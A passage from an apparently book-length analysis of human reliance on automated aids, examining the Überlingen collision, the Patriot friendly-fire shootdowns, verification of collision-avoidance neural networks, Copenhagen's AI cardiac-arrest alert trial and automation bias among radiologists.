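A heat map takes seconds to read. A bright spot on a marker outside the body could justify a second look, but a bright spot on the lung doesn't show that the network ignored which hospital the image came from, because most regions of the NIH images were enough to identify the hospital. Under the earlier rule for checking, C is small because the map is quick to read, but d, the share of errors caught, may be small too, and a map that highlights the wrong place could lead a doctor to reject a correct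 score, which raises f. Whether people decide better with such explanations has to be tested experimentally. Written reasons take a little longer to read and are useful to the doctor for the facts they cite. If the reasons include a raised white cell count, she can check the blood test, which is useful even if the count had nothing to do with the model's answer.

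## The Überlingen collision and the Patriot shootdowns

In July 2002 an airline crew overruled a correct instruction from a collision-avoidance computer, and 71 people died. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that their computers had classified as missiles, killing three aircrew. None of these computers used a neural network, and engineers could read their programs. But the people on duty had about a minute or less, so they could not check the computers' calculations and had to decide which source to believe.

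### Fifty seconds over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July a Russian Tupolev airliner was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was taking cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were flying at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed near the German town of Überlingen, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers. It tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will reach its closest point. At that altitude, it warns the crew of traffic about 48 seconds before that point and, if the danger remains, instructs them to climb or descend about 35 seconds before it. The two aircraft's computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

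The German air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits. |
| 43 | The controller starts to instruct the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet. |
| 36 | As he finishes, TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's pilot is already pushing the nose down, and the Boeing's captain starts down within two seconds. |
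| 33 | A co-pilot in the Tupolev points out that TCAS says "climb". The instructor in command answers that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction. |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not hear. |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster, and the co-pilot repeats "climb". |
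| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

If both crews had obeyed TCAS at the standard rate of 1,500 feet per minute, one climbing and the other descending, the aircraft would have gained 50 feet of separation every second. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, simulated the encounter and found that this would have kept them safely apart. The controller's plan came too late to preserve the required distance, but it might have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The Tupolev, following the controller, descended about 1,100 feet before the impact and would have passed beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, but the Boeing's crew was following TCAS, which had told them to descend too.

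The Tupolev's crew could do little to check one instruction against the other. They had followed the Boeing on their TCAS display for over a minute before the first warning and had seen its lights, but nobody can reliably judge the height or path of distant lights on a dark night. The controller also told them the traffic was ahead to the right when it was ahead to the left, and the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky.

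The most useful fact for a pilot to know was that an instruction to climb almost certainly meant the other crew had an instruction to descend. With that knowledge, he could have chosen at once, without understanding how TCAS had calculated the danger. A pilot who didn't already know it had no way of finding it out in 36 seconds.

This counts as under-reliance, but the crew did not necessarily distrust the machine. The BFU suggested that the instructor may have had reservations about TCAS, may have expected a controller to be right, or may not have known that TCAS coordinates its instructions, but it could not tell which. It thought the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The instructor had already committed to descending, and the only person who questioned the descent was a co-pilot with no official role on the flight.

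People on the ground had better opportunities to prevent the collision. The controller was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, which managers had allowed on quiet nights for years. He was covering two workstations and trying to telephone an airport about a late arrival. Technicians had disconnected the main telephone lines and put the radar into a reduced mode, without the visual alert that would have shown him the conflict two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his own system about two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich. An alarm sounded in Zurich with 32 seconds left, but nobody there heard it.

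The controller also did not know about the TCAS instructions, because no automatic link sent them to the ground. After seeing the Tupolev start to descend, he thought the problem was solved and turned back to the late arrival.

### The manuals and the priority rule

The Tupolev crew's flight manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction. But it also called visual lookout and obeying controllers the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS an additional one, and one of its tables listed "climb, climb" as a "recommendation to the crew". The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control. A pilot could take that to mean TCAS applied only when no controller was dealing with the conflict, though the designers intended TCAS to override the controller at the last moment.

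International texts had the same problem. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS instruction, but the warning was in an annex that consisted mostly of technical specifications. ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement". The Boeing's operator based its training on clearer American guidance and included TCAS in simulator sessions. The Tupolev's pilots had attended a TCAS course but had never practised using it in a simulator, and their airline flew few routes that required the system. In 2002 the commander had made 12 flights in regions where TCAS was compulsory, and the instructor had made four.

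A Japan Airlines crew had made the same choice in January 2001, following a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was instructing them to climb, and nearly collided with another of the airline's jets. This is evidence that the rules had left a gap, rather than that the Überlingen crew were unusually stubborn or badly trained.

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS whatever a controller had told them. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to it. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports Eurocontrol's view that TCAS takes precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the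 ground.

The rule is easy to justify under the earlier test for when a check is worth its delay. The crew is supposed to start the manoeuvre within five seconds, so even a short discussion uses up much of the available time. Pilots also have no better evidence than TCAS, so their check of its instruction is weak and may lead them to reject a correct one, as happened here.

The rule can't guarantee that the other crew will obey it, so engineers also improved the software. The 2002 version of TCAS could reverse its instructions mid-encounter, but the Überlingen encounter did not meet the conditions for a reversal. Eurocontrol found that a modification developed before the accident would have triggered one, and that this would have saved both aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it. A later version of TCAS included an improved form of that modification.

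### How a Patriot battery classified aircraft

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In Iraq its main task was to shoot down ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The battery's computer compared the speed, height and path of each radar track with stored descriptions of aircraft and missile types, then displayed a symbol for the best match.

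The battery also sent a coded radio query known as IFF, for "identification friend or foe", which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The lack of an answer is poor evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly one with a broken transponder doesn't answer either.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a US Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew queried the track, got no reply and fired, killing the two men in the Tornado, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

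The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. It found that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide instead of those expected in Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of identification. The battery's main communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

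On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire, and that the system, which was in automatic mode, fired once they were ready. If that is right, the error was in not understanding what the system would do next, rather than in accepting a wrong recommendation as the first crew did. Weighing the evidence about the track more carefully would not have corrected it.

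In a third incident, between these two, a Patriot radar tracked another US fighter, which attacked the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The pilot's side had mistaken the battery for an enemy one.

### Unwarranted trust or failed identification

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had studied Patriot crews for many years, blamed how the Army had combined automation with training. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he describes an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation", a phrase he takes from an Army general. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but the Army didn't fully fix the problem or teach crews to recognise it. Crews trained largely through drills with set responses to standard attacks, so they got little practice with tracks that made no sense. Hawley argues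 that supervising an automated system takes more expertise than operating a manual one, because the operator has to know when the automation is likely to fail.

The British board supports much of this. It found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, also found that operators had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks.

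Such attacks never came. The panel counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, against some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Suppose a computer recognised all nine missiles and mistook one flight in 5,000 for a missile. It would produce about eight false alarms, so nearly half of its missile classifications would be wrong. The real figure is unknown, since some flights never came near a Patriot radar and others passed several. But a crew told only that the system was over 99.9% accurate would have had a poor idea of how often to believe its missile classifications.

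Others put more weight on equipment and rules. The Defense Science Board listed the identification system first among the shortfalls it found. The system had performed very poorly in many training exercises, and the panel could not understand why nobody had properly fixed it. The panel also found that Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and ships did not reliably share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". The British board criticised the rules of engagement for letting a crew fire in self-defence at anything the computer classified as an anti-radiation missile, with too little protection for friendly aircraft. On this view, the first crew did roughly what their superiors had authorised, given the evidence from their equipment.

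For the Tornado, this second explanation seems closer to the immediate cause. A working transponder would probably have saved the aircraft even if the Patriot crew trusted their computer completely. The crew also did the check available to them, and the lack of a reply was consistent with the computer's classification. Jovchevski and colleagues' requirement that the operator had contrary evidence is therefore hard to meet, unless we count evidence the crew could have got by waiting. Waiting would have been dangerous if a real missile was on its way. Hawley's account better explains why nobody had prepared the crew to consider waiting. It also covers other failures, since some transponder will always break in a war with 41,000 flights.

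Opacity played a limited part in the Patriot shootdowns. Programmers knew the criteria for classifying a track as a missile and could have given crews a list of the friendly flight paths most likely to meet them. But the symbol on the screen did not show how closely a track matched those criteria. A better display might have helped, but it could not have supplied the missing transponder reply or link to other radars.

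### Why a fixed rule suits TCAS

The two inquiries led to opposite recommendations. After Überlingen, investigators wanted pilots to obey the machine at once, whereas the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more oversight and control. According to SpaceNews's summary, the panel found that the Patriot systems had too much autonomy.

Part of the reason is that TCAS has a much narrower task than Patriot. It estimates whether two aircraft will come too close and chooses a vertical manoeuvre, without having to decide what the other aircraft is or whether its pilot is hostile. Engineers can simulate huge numbers of these encounters because aircraft move in predictable ways and neither crew is trying to deceive the system. TCAS also coordinates the manoeuvres between the two aircraft, so each is safer when both crews obey. A pilot who follows his own judgement instead breaks that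 coordination, even if his plan would have been sensible without TCAS.

The consequences of error also differ: a needless TCAS instruction usually means an unplanned climb or descent of a few hundred feet, while a needless Patriot launch may kill a friendly crew. Ignoring a real missile may be just as bad, so neither "always fire" nor "always wait" is a safe rule for a battery. Commanders can still set narrower rules in advance, such as forbidding automatic fire where friendly aircraft are expected, or requiring a second source for certain kinds of track. That way, people can do some of the checking when they have hours to do it.

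### Proving things about collision-avoidance networks

TCAS follows handwritten rules, while its successor, ACAS X, uses tables that engineers calculate in advance. For each combination of positions, speeds and previous instruction, a table gives every possible next instruction an estimated penalty that reflects both the risk of collision and the nuisance of needless alerts. The computer looks up the situation and picks the instruction with the lowest penalty.

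The table for an early drone version, ACAS Xu, took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for some aircraft hardware. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Kyle Julian and colleagues therefore proposed training neural networks to approximate the table. A set of 45 small networks did this in under 3 megabytes. Each takes five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading relative to the drone's, and the two speeds. It returns a score, where lower is better, for each of five instructions: turn left or right, gently or sharply, or do nothing.

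Using a neural network saved memory, but it replaced a table that engineers could inspect entry by entry with a calculation they could not follow. Simulations could test many encounters, but not all of the infinitely many possible ones. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues showed how to prove some statements about all of them.

Each network has 300 hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted total and outputs that total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Once we fix which units are positive and which are zero, the whole network reduces to linear equations that a standard method can solve. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, far too many to try. Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to, so it can rule out vast numbers of combinations at once.

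The program proves a property by searching for a counterexample and showing that none exists. The researchers asked whether a network could ever recommend "do nothing" when another aircraft was almost directly ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching head-on at high speed. The program proved that no input in that region could produce this recommendation in any of the 42 networks they tested for it. They did not need to know what any hidden unit in these opaque networks represented.

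The proof covers less than it may seem to, because a network could pass this test and still warn the drone too late. In that region the aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more and are less than a second from meeting, so a turn ordered then would hardly change their paths. Some other properties failed. For instance, the program found an input for which a network broke a rule about what to advise after a gentle left turn when the aircraft were far apart in height. Engineers can use such a counterexample to correct the network before anyone flies with it.

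Later programs made the proofs much faster. Shiqi Wang and colleagues (2018) reported that their program, ReluVal, was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. But a proof about one output does not show that two aircraft will miss each other, because that depends on a series of instructions and on how the aircraft respond. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer (2019) combined limits on the networks' outputs with a calculation of every path the aircraft could then take. They proved that some networks modelled on ACAS X were safe if the aircraft moved within set limits, but found potentially unsafe encounters when they loosened those limits.

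Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran (2022) tested the original ACAS Xu networks and found collisions, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and another aircraft flying in a straight line, all of which should have made the system's task easier. Their result is consistent with the proofs by Katz and colleagues, which concerned single decisions. The networks were an early research prototype, so the collisions don't show that the ACAS X tables in general are unsafe.

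A proof about a network can also fail to hold on the computer that runs it. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard (2020) showed that tiny rounding errors, which many verification programs ignore, could produce wrong outputs on inputs that a program had declared safe. A proof that assumes the crew obeys would not have helped at Überlingen, where TCAS gave the right instruction and one crew did not follow it. Researchers can include delayed or wrong responses in the proof, but they have to decide which ones.

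The method is also harder to apply to the chest X-ray networks. Each collision-avoidance network has about 13,000 weights, while Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network had nearly seven million parameters. Faster computers may make larger networks practical to verify, but engineers would still need a property to prove. They can define "directly ahead and approaching" with a few limits on distance, angle and speed. Nobody has a comparable definition of pneumonia in terms of pixel brightness, and anyone who did could use it to diagnose the disease without the network.

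## Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen's emergency call centre

Between September 2018 and December 2019, Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested a neural network that analysed live emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. The network recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and on average did so sooner. Yet dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who did not. Unlike the Patriot crews, who had almost no way to check their computer's classification, a dispatcher who doubts an alert can ask the caller another question.

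### Recognising an arrest by telephone

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood and the patient loses consciousness, so someone else has to call for help. The dispatcher has to work out what has happened from the caller's description, then send an ambulance and tell the caller how to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which means pressing on the chest to keep blood moving.

The chance of survival falls by 10% for each minute before a defibrillator shocks the heart, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022). The figure comes from older research and describes delay to the shock rather than delay in recognising the arrest. A shock helps only with certain heart rhythms, which about a fifth of the patients in the Copenhagen trial had. Without CPR, survival is unlikely after 15 minutes, according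 to *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), an analysis of the Copenhagen system.

Cardiac arrests make up about 1% of Copenhagen's emergency calls, and they are easy to miss. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) cites a review which found that dispatchers recognise 79% of them, with a range from 46% to 98%. The most common obstacle is agonal breathing, the gasps that many patients make after the heart has stopped. Callers describe it as snoring or weak breathing, and both callers and dispatchers often mistake it for normal breathing. Dispatchers also do worse when the caller is not with the patient. One study that the 2024 paper reviews, *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (Alfsen, Møller and colleagues, 2015), examined 21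 Copenhagen cases and found that dispatchers became more passive when the caller was a health professional, which suggests that people can defer to a source that sounds expert even when no computer is involved.

### From speech to an alert

The Danish company Corti built the system. According to Hildt, a convolutional neural network, the same broad type as the X-ray networks, turns the call's audio into text. A second program, a classifier, uses the text to predict whether the call concerns a cardiac arrest. During the trial, the system recalculated the probability every second from everything said so far and produced an alert once the probability passed a fixed threshold.

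The two main papers on the system do not report the networks' size, the threshold or the words that raise the probability. Amann and colleagues note that the model is proprietary, so commercial secrecy adds to the opacity from its complexity.

The system also analyses what the dispatcher says. A dispatcher who suspects an arrest will ask about breathing and consciousness, and those questions could themselves raise the network's estimated probability of an arrest. If so, the network would be detecting the dispatcher's suspicion as well as the patient's condition, a shortcut similar to relying on the hospital markers on the X-rays. Neither paper reports a test for this.

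### The recorded calls

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran the system on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. They tested it only on recordings it had not been trained on, and compared its results with the cardiac arrests the dispatchers had recognised at the time.

The system recognised 84.1% of the arrests (95% confidence interval 81.6 to 86.3) and the dispatchers 72.5% (69.5 to 75.4). The median time to recognition was 44 seconds for the system and 54 for the dispatchers. But 20.9% of the system's alerts were correct, compared with 33.0% of the dispatchers' suspicions. Over the year, the system would have raised about 2,900 false alarms, compared with about 1,300 for the dispatchers. The dispatchers' figure is less certain because the researchers found the dispatchers'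 false alarms by searching the call logs for words such as "lifeless".

The system and the dispatchers mostly recognised the same arrests. The system recognised 655 of the 665 arrests that dispatchers had recognised (over 98%), but only 117 of the 253 they had missed (about 46%), where its help was needed. This may be partly because it classified each call at the end of the recording, when the dispatcher might already have mentioned an arrest or given CPR instructions. That can't be the whole explanation, since the system was usually faster than the dispatchers, but a live alert has to come earlier in the call, when less information is available.

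### The randomised trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, then tested the system on live calls. It processed 169,049 calls, but about a quarter of the centre's calls went unprocessed because the server was too small. Whenever the system flagged a possible arrest in an eligible call, a random number program determined whether the dispatcher would see the alert. Of the trial's 5,242 calls, the program assigned 2,581 to a visible alert and 2,661 to a suppressed one, for which the system recorded only the time.

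The alert appeared prominently on the dispatcher's main screen. It read "Suspect cardiac arrest", according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*, a copy of the trial's registration. The alert gave no reason or confidence level, so one that had barely passed the threshold looked the same as one far above it.

Accounts differ on what dispatchers had to do after an alert. According to the trial paper, they could ignore it or follow it, and if they followed it they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor at once. Amann and colleagues, who include two of the trial's researchers, say dispatchers had to ask the caller again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, and could then dismiss the alert. Under the first account, dispatchers could skip this check.

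The researchers later looked up every call in the national cardiac arrest registry. They removed the false alerts and some other cases, such as those where someone had started CPR before calling, which left 654 real arrests.

| Outcome | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert suppressed (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time of the alert | 83 seconds | 80 seconds |
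| Average time of the dispatcher's recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time of CPR instructions | 151 seconds | 149 seconds |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Blomberg and colleagues gave no confidence intervals, but the published figures are enough to estimate some. The difference in recognition was 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1.6 to 6.8. (The paper gives a P value of 0.15, while a standard two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.23; neither is significant.) The difference in recognition time was about one second, with an interval of roughly 15 seconds either way. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but could easily have missed a modest one, such as an improvement of ten seconds, which was the system's median lead over dispatchers in the recorded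 calls.

The trial did not compare survival between the groups. It also did not test whether false alerts caused commission errors, because the researchers removed those alerts before comparing the groups. Dispatchers saw 2,122 false alerts and did not see another 2,161. Comparing how often they sent a full cardiac arrest response in each set would have shown whether the alerts had this effect, but the paper reports the responses for both sets combined.

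### Why the alerts changed so little

Dispatchers had little room to improve. Without alerts they recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial, compared with 72.5% in the older recordings. This is partly because the trial included only arrests that the system had flagged, and in the recordings dispatchers had also recognised most of the arrests it flagged. Over the same 16 months, dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all arrests in the calls that the system processed. The researchers had planned the trial's size around a ten-point improvement, which was impossible from 90.5%.

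This ceiling explains why the difference had to be small, but not why dispatchers missed 22 of the 318 arrests with an alert on the screen. At the control group's rate, they would have missed about 30 without alerts. The best estimate is therefore that the alerts helped them recognise about eight arrests they would otherwise have missed, though the true number could be anywhere from zero to more than 20.

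On average, the alerts came early enough to help. Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds later, compared with 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared for dispatchers whose alerts were suppressed. If dispatchers had acted promptly on the alerts, the gap should have been wider. Averages don't show how often a dispatcher had already recognised the arrest when the alert appeared, so some alerts may still have come too late to help.

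Dispatchers may have ignored the system because more than four in five of the alerts they saw were false. But they did not face the constant alarms that wear people down on hospital wards. The whole centre saw about five alerts a day, so any one dispatcher would have seen them only occasionally. The bigger problem may have been that even a correct alert seldom identified an arrest that the dispatcher would have missed. If about 30 of the 2,581 visible alerts did so, that is roughly one in 85. The others were false or concerned an arrest that she would have recognised anyway, though perhaps later. A dispatcher could work for months without seeing an alert make a difference, and learn from experience that she could safely ignore the alerts.

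She would have been wrong to do so if the aim was to miss as few arrests as possible. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that following every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more arrests but sent a full response to 1,519 more calls, about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. Ambulance trips with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what else those ambulances would have been doing, which the trial did not measure.

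Amann and colleagues suspect that the lack of reasons also led dispatchers to distrust the alerts. They further argue that without an explanation a dispatcher can only obey or refuse, so the system doesn't really support her decision. I think this is too strong, because she can also question the caller and use the answer without understanding the network. Such a question takes a few seconds, which makes it an easy check by the earlier rule.

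Asking about breathing again may also be a weak check. Among the 117 arrests in the older recordings that the system caught and the dispatcher missed, the dispatcher had addressed breathing in 93% of the calls with usable information, and consciousness in 87%. So in most of these calls, asking about breathing had already failed to reveal the arrest. A caller who mistakes gasping for breathing will probably give the same answer when asked again. It might work better to ask the caller to say "now" each time the patient takes a breath.

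Giving a reason for the alert might help if it directed the dispatcher to the right question. Amann and colleagues suggest highlighting the words that contributed most to the alert, using a post-hoc method such as LIME, which changes the input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. If "snoring" were highlighted, a dispatcher might realise that the caller had described agonal breathing. But the highlights could also be misleading, like the heat maps, and the dispatcher would have to read them while talking to a frightened caller.

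The trial can't show whether dispatchers distrusted alerts because some were false or because they lacked reasons, since every alert came from the same error-prone system and none came with a reason. The trial's researchers also did not ask dispatchers why they ignored alerts. Separating the two causes would require varying the errors and the reasons independently, for example by showing the same alerts with and without highlighted words. Amann and colleagues' statement that dispatchers "rarely adequately acted" on alerts goes beyond the evidence, since dispatchers recognised 93% of the arrests for which they saw an alert.

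The same dispatchers also handled calls with and without alerts. Seeing alerts in some calls could have made them listen more carefully in the others, and so hidden some of the benefit. One aim listed in the trial's registration, which Syfrah republishes, was to find out whether any gain came from the alerts or from this closer attention. Dispatchers recognised a larger share of arrests during the trial than in 2014, but much else could have changed in those four years.

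Dispatchers recognised 600 of the 654 arrests but gave CPR instructions in only 414 calls. An alert to suspect cardiac arrest does not help a patient whose arrest the dispatcher has already recognised, so much of that gap would have remained even if dispatchers had followed every alert.

### After the trial

*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), an assessment by outside experts and the Copenhagen team, reports that Copenhagen began using the system in autumn 2020. The trial had ended by then without showing that the alerts helped. The case for using the system was that it caught arrests that dispatchers missed, but the service still had to persuade dispatchers to act on its alerts.

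Blomberg and colleagues thought in hindsight that they should have given dispatchers more training on the system, and they called for fewer false alerts. *Dispatcher-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2019) describes the Copenhagen service's separate plan for a randomised trial of short, frequent simulation sessions for dispatchers. These sessions are meant to improve dispatchers' own recognition of cardiac arrest and the instructions they give, which could help with arrests that the software misses.

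Byrsell, Claesson and colleagues tested a similar system in Sweden on recorded calls, at several false-alarm rates (*Machine learning can support dispatchers*, 2021). Sujan and colleagues report that the study confirmed the Danish finding that the software recognised arrests better and faster than people. But a study of recordings can't show whether dispatchers would act on the alerts, which was the difficulty in Copenhagen.

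Sujan and colleagues, two of whom worked for Corti, planned to study the company's system for the Welsh Ambulance Service. They proposed to interview 15 to 20 staff about its safety and to test it in simulation. Training the system is harder in Wales because callers may speak English or Welsh, and there are few recordings of cardiac arrest calls in Welsh. The researchers also criticised the Copenhagen trial for measuring only accuracy and speed, without investigating why dispatchers using the software did no better than dispatchers alone.

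Juul Grabmayr and colleagues searched the research on dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrest up to June 2024 and found 62 relevant studies, of which only the Copenhagen trial was randomised. Services have also tried to speed up other steps, and *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* describes apps that alert nearby volunteers and drones that deliver defibrillators. These may shorten the wait for treatment, but they depend on someone first recognising the arrest.

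### What ambulance crews think of AI under stress

Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American emergency medical technicians and paramedics, but no dispatchers, in June and July 2025 for *From 911 to Hospital*. Few used AI while treating patients, so most of their views were about tools they had to imagine.

Nineteen of the 25 worried about inaccurate or invented output, and 15 thought AI could add to their mental load or distract them. Nine were concerned about legal liability. One paramedic said that if the AI recommended the wrong protocol, "I'm still the one who's, you know, held liable for it." Four expected AI to take too long to use, particularly if they had to check its answers against another source. Nine feared overreliance and loss of skill, especially among less experienced colleagues.

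They had reason to care whether the call centre recognised a cardiac arrest. Nineteen of them described information getting distorted as it passed from caller to dispatcher to crew, and one had gone to calls reported as abdominal pain and found a patient in full cardiac arrest. Some services already use AI to interpret callers' speech, but one technician complained that it asked only "a few simple, really basic questions".

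When asked about pressure, nine said that people in an emergency fall back on their training and protocols rather than rise to the occasion. Hou and colleagues cite a simulation in which stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated and remembered the case less well. This suggests that an alert would work better if it triggered a response that dispatchers had practised many times, such as asking a set question about breathing, than if they had to decide during the call how far to believe it.

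## Mammograms and pathology slides read with AI advice

The Copenhagen dispatchers recognised about as many cardiac arrests with alerts as without them. Radiologists in a German-led experiment seem to have followed a supposed AI much more readily, even when it was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

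| Readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without suggestions, so the result doesn't show that wrong advice cut accuracy from 80% to 20%, although people often quote it that way. The table compares two groups of mammograms read by the same radiologists, one with right suggestions and one with wrong ones. The 12 misleading cases may have been harder than the others, and the radiologists would have misjudged some of them anyway. The right suggestions probably helped as well. If they did, and if the two groups were equally hard, unaided accuracy was below 80% and the wrong advice lowered it by less than 60 points.

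The inexperienced readers still got only two or three of the 12 misleading cases right. Without the advice, they would have scored that low only if those mammograms happened to be unusually hard. When the suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that tested the system only on cases it handled well would have seen hardly any difference between a beginner and a radiologist with 15 years of experience.

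Inexperienced readers were especially likely to go along with a suggestion that was too suspicious. Their bias in these cases averaged 4.0 on the researchers' scale, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. This resembles the preference for acting among Skitka's students in the reactor story. A radiologist who accepts a needless alarm usually causes extra tests, while one who rejects a real alarm may miss a cancer.

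The size of the effect doesn't carry over to a clinic. The AI was simulated, no patient depended on the answers, and 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that this error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. He takes the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but doesn't use its percentages as an estimate for routine screening.

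Opacity and time pressure also seem unlikely to explain what happened. Radiologists could check a wrong suggestion against the mammogram itself, and reading mammograms was their routine work. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the interface could also show a heat map. The readers got faster as the experiment went on, which may reflect familiarity with the software or less scrutiny. Sánchez cites another experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy about equally in both cases, which suggests that doctors defer to advice that sounds competent, whether or not a machine produced it.

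### The same images without the machine

The later study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes the unaided readings that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries of the brain) on 20 scans, once with AI marks and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Thirty readings per group is very few, but the comparison is cleaner because the images were the same both times.

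Those are commission errors. Omission errors may matter more in screening, where a cancer that nobody marks can go unnoticed until it causes symptoms. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes an eye-tracking study by Adnan Taib's group at the University of Nottingham, published in July 2026, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers caught a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The researchers had included many AI errors in the test set. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, counts 14 false negatives and 14 false positives among the 60 cases.

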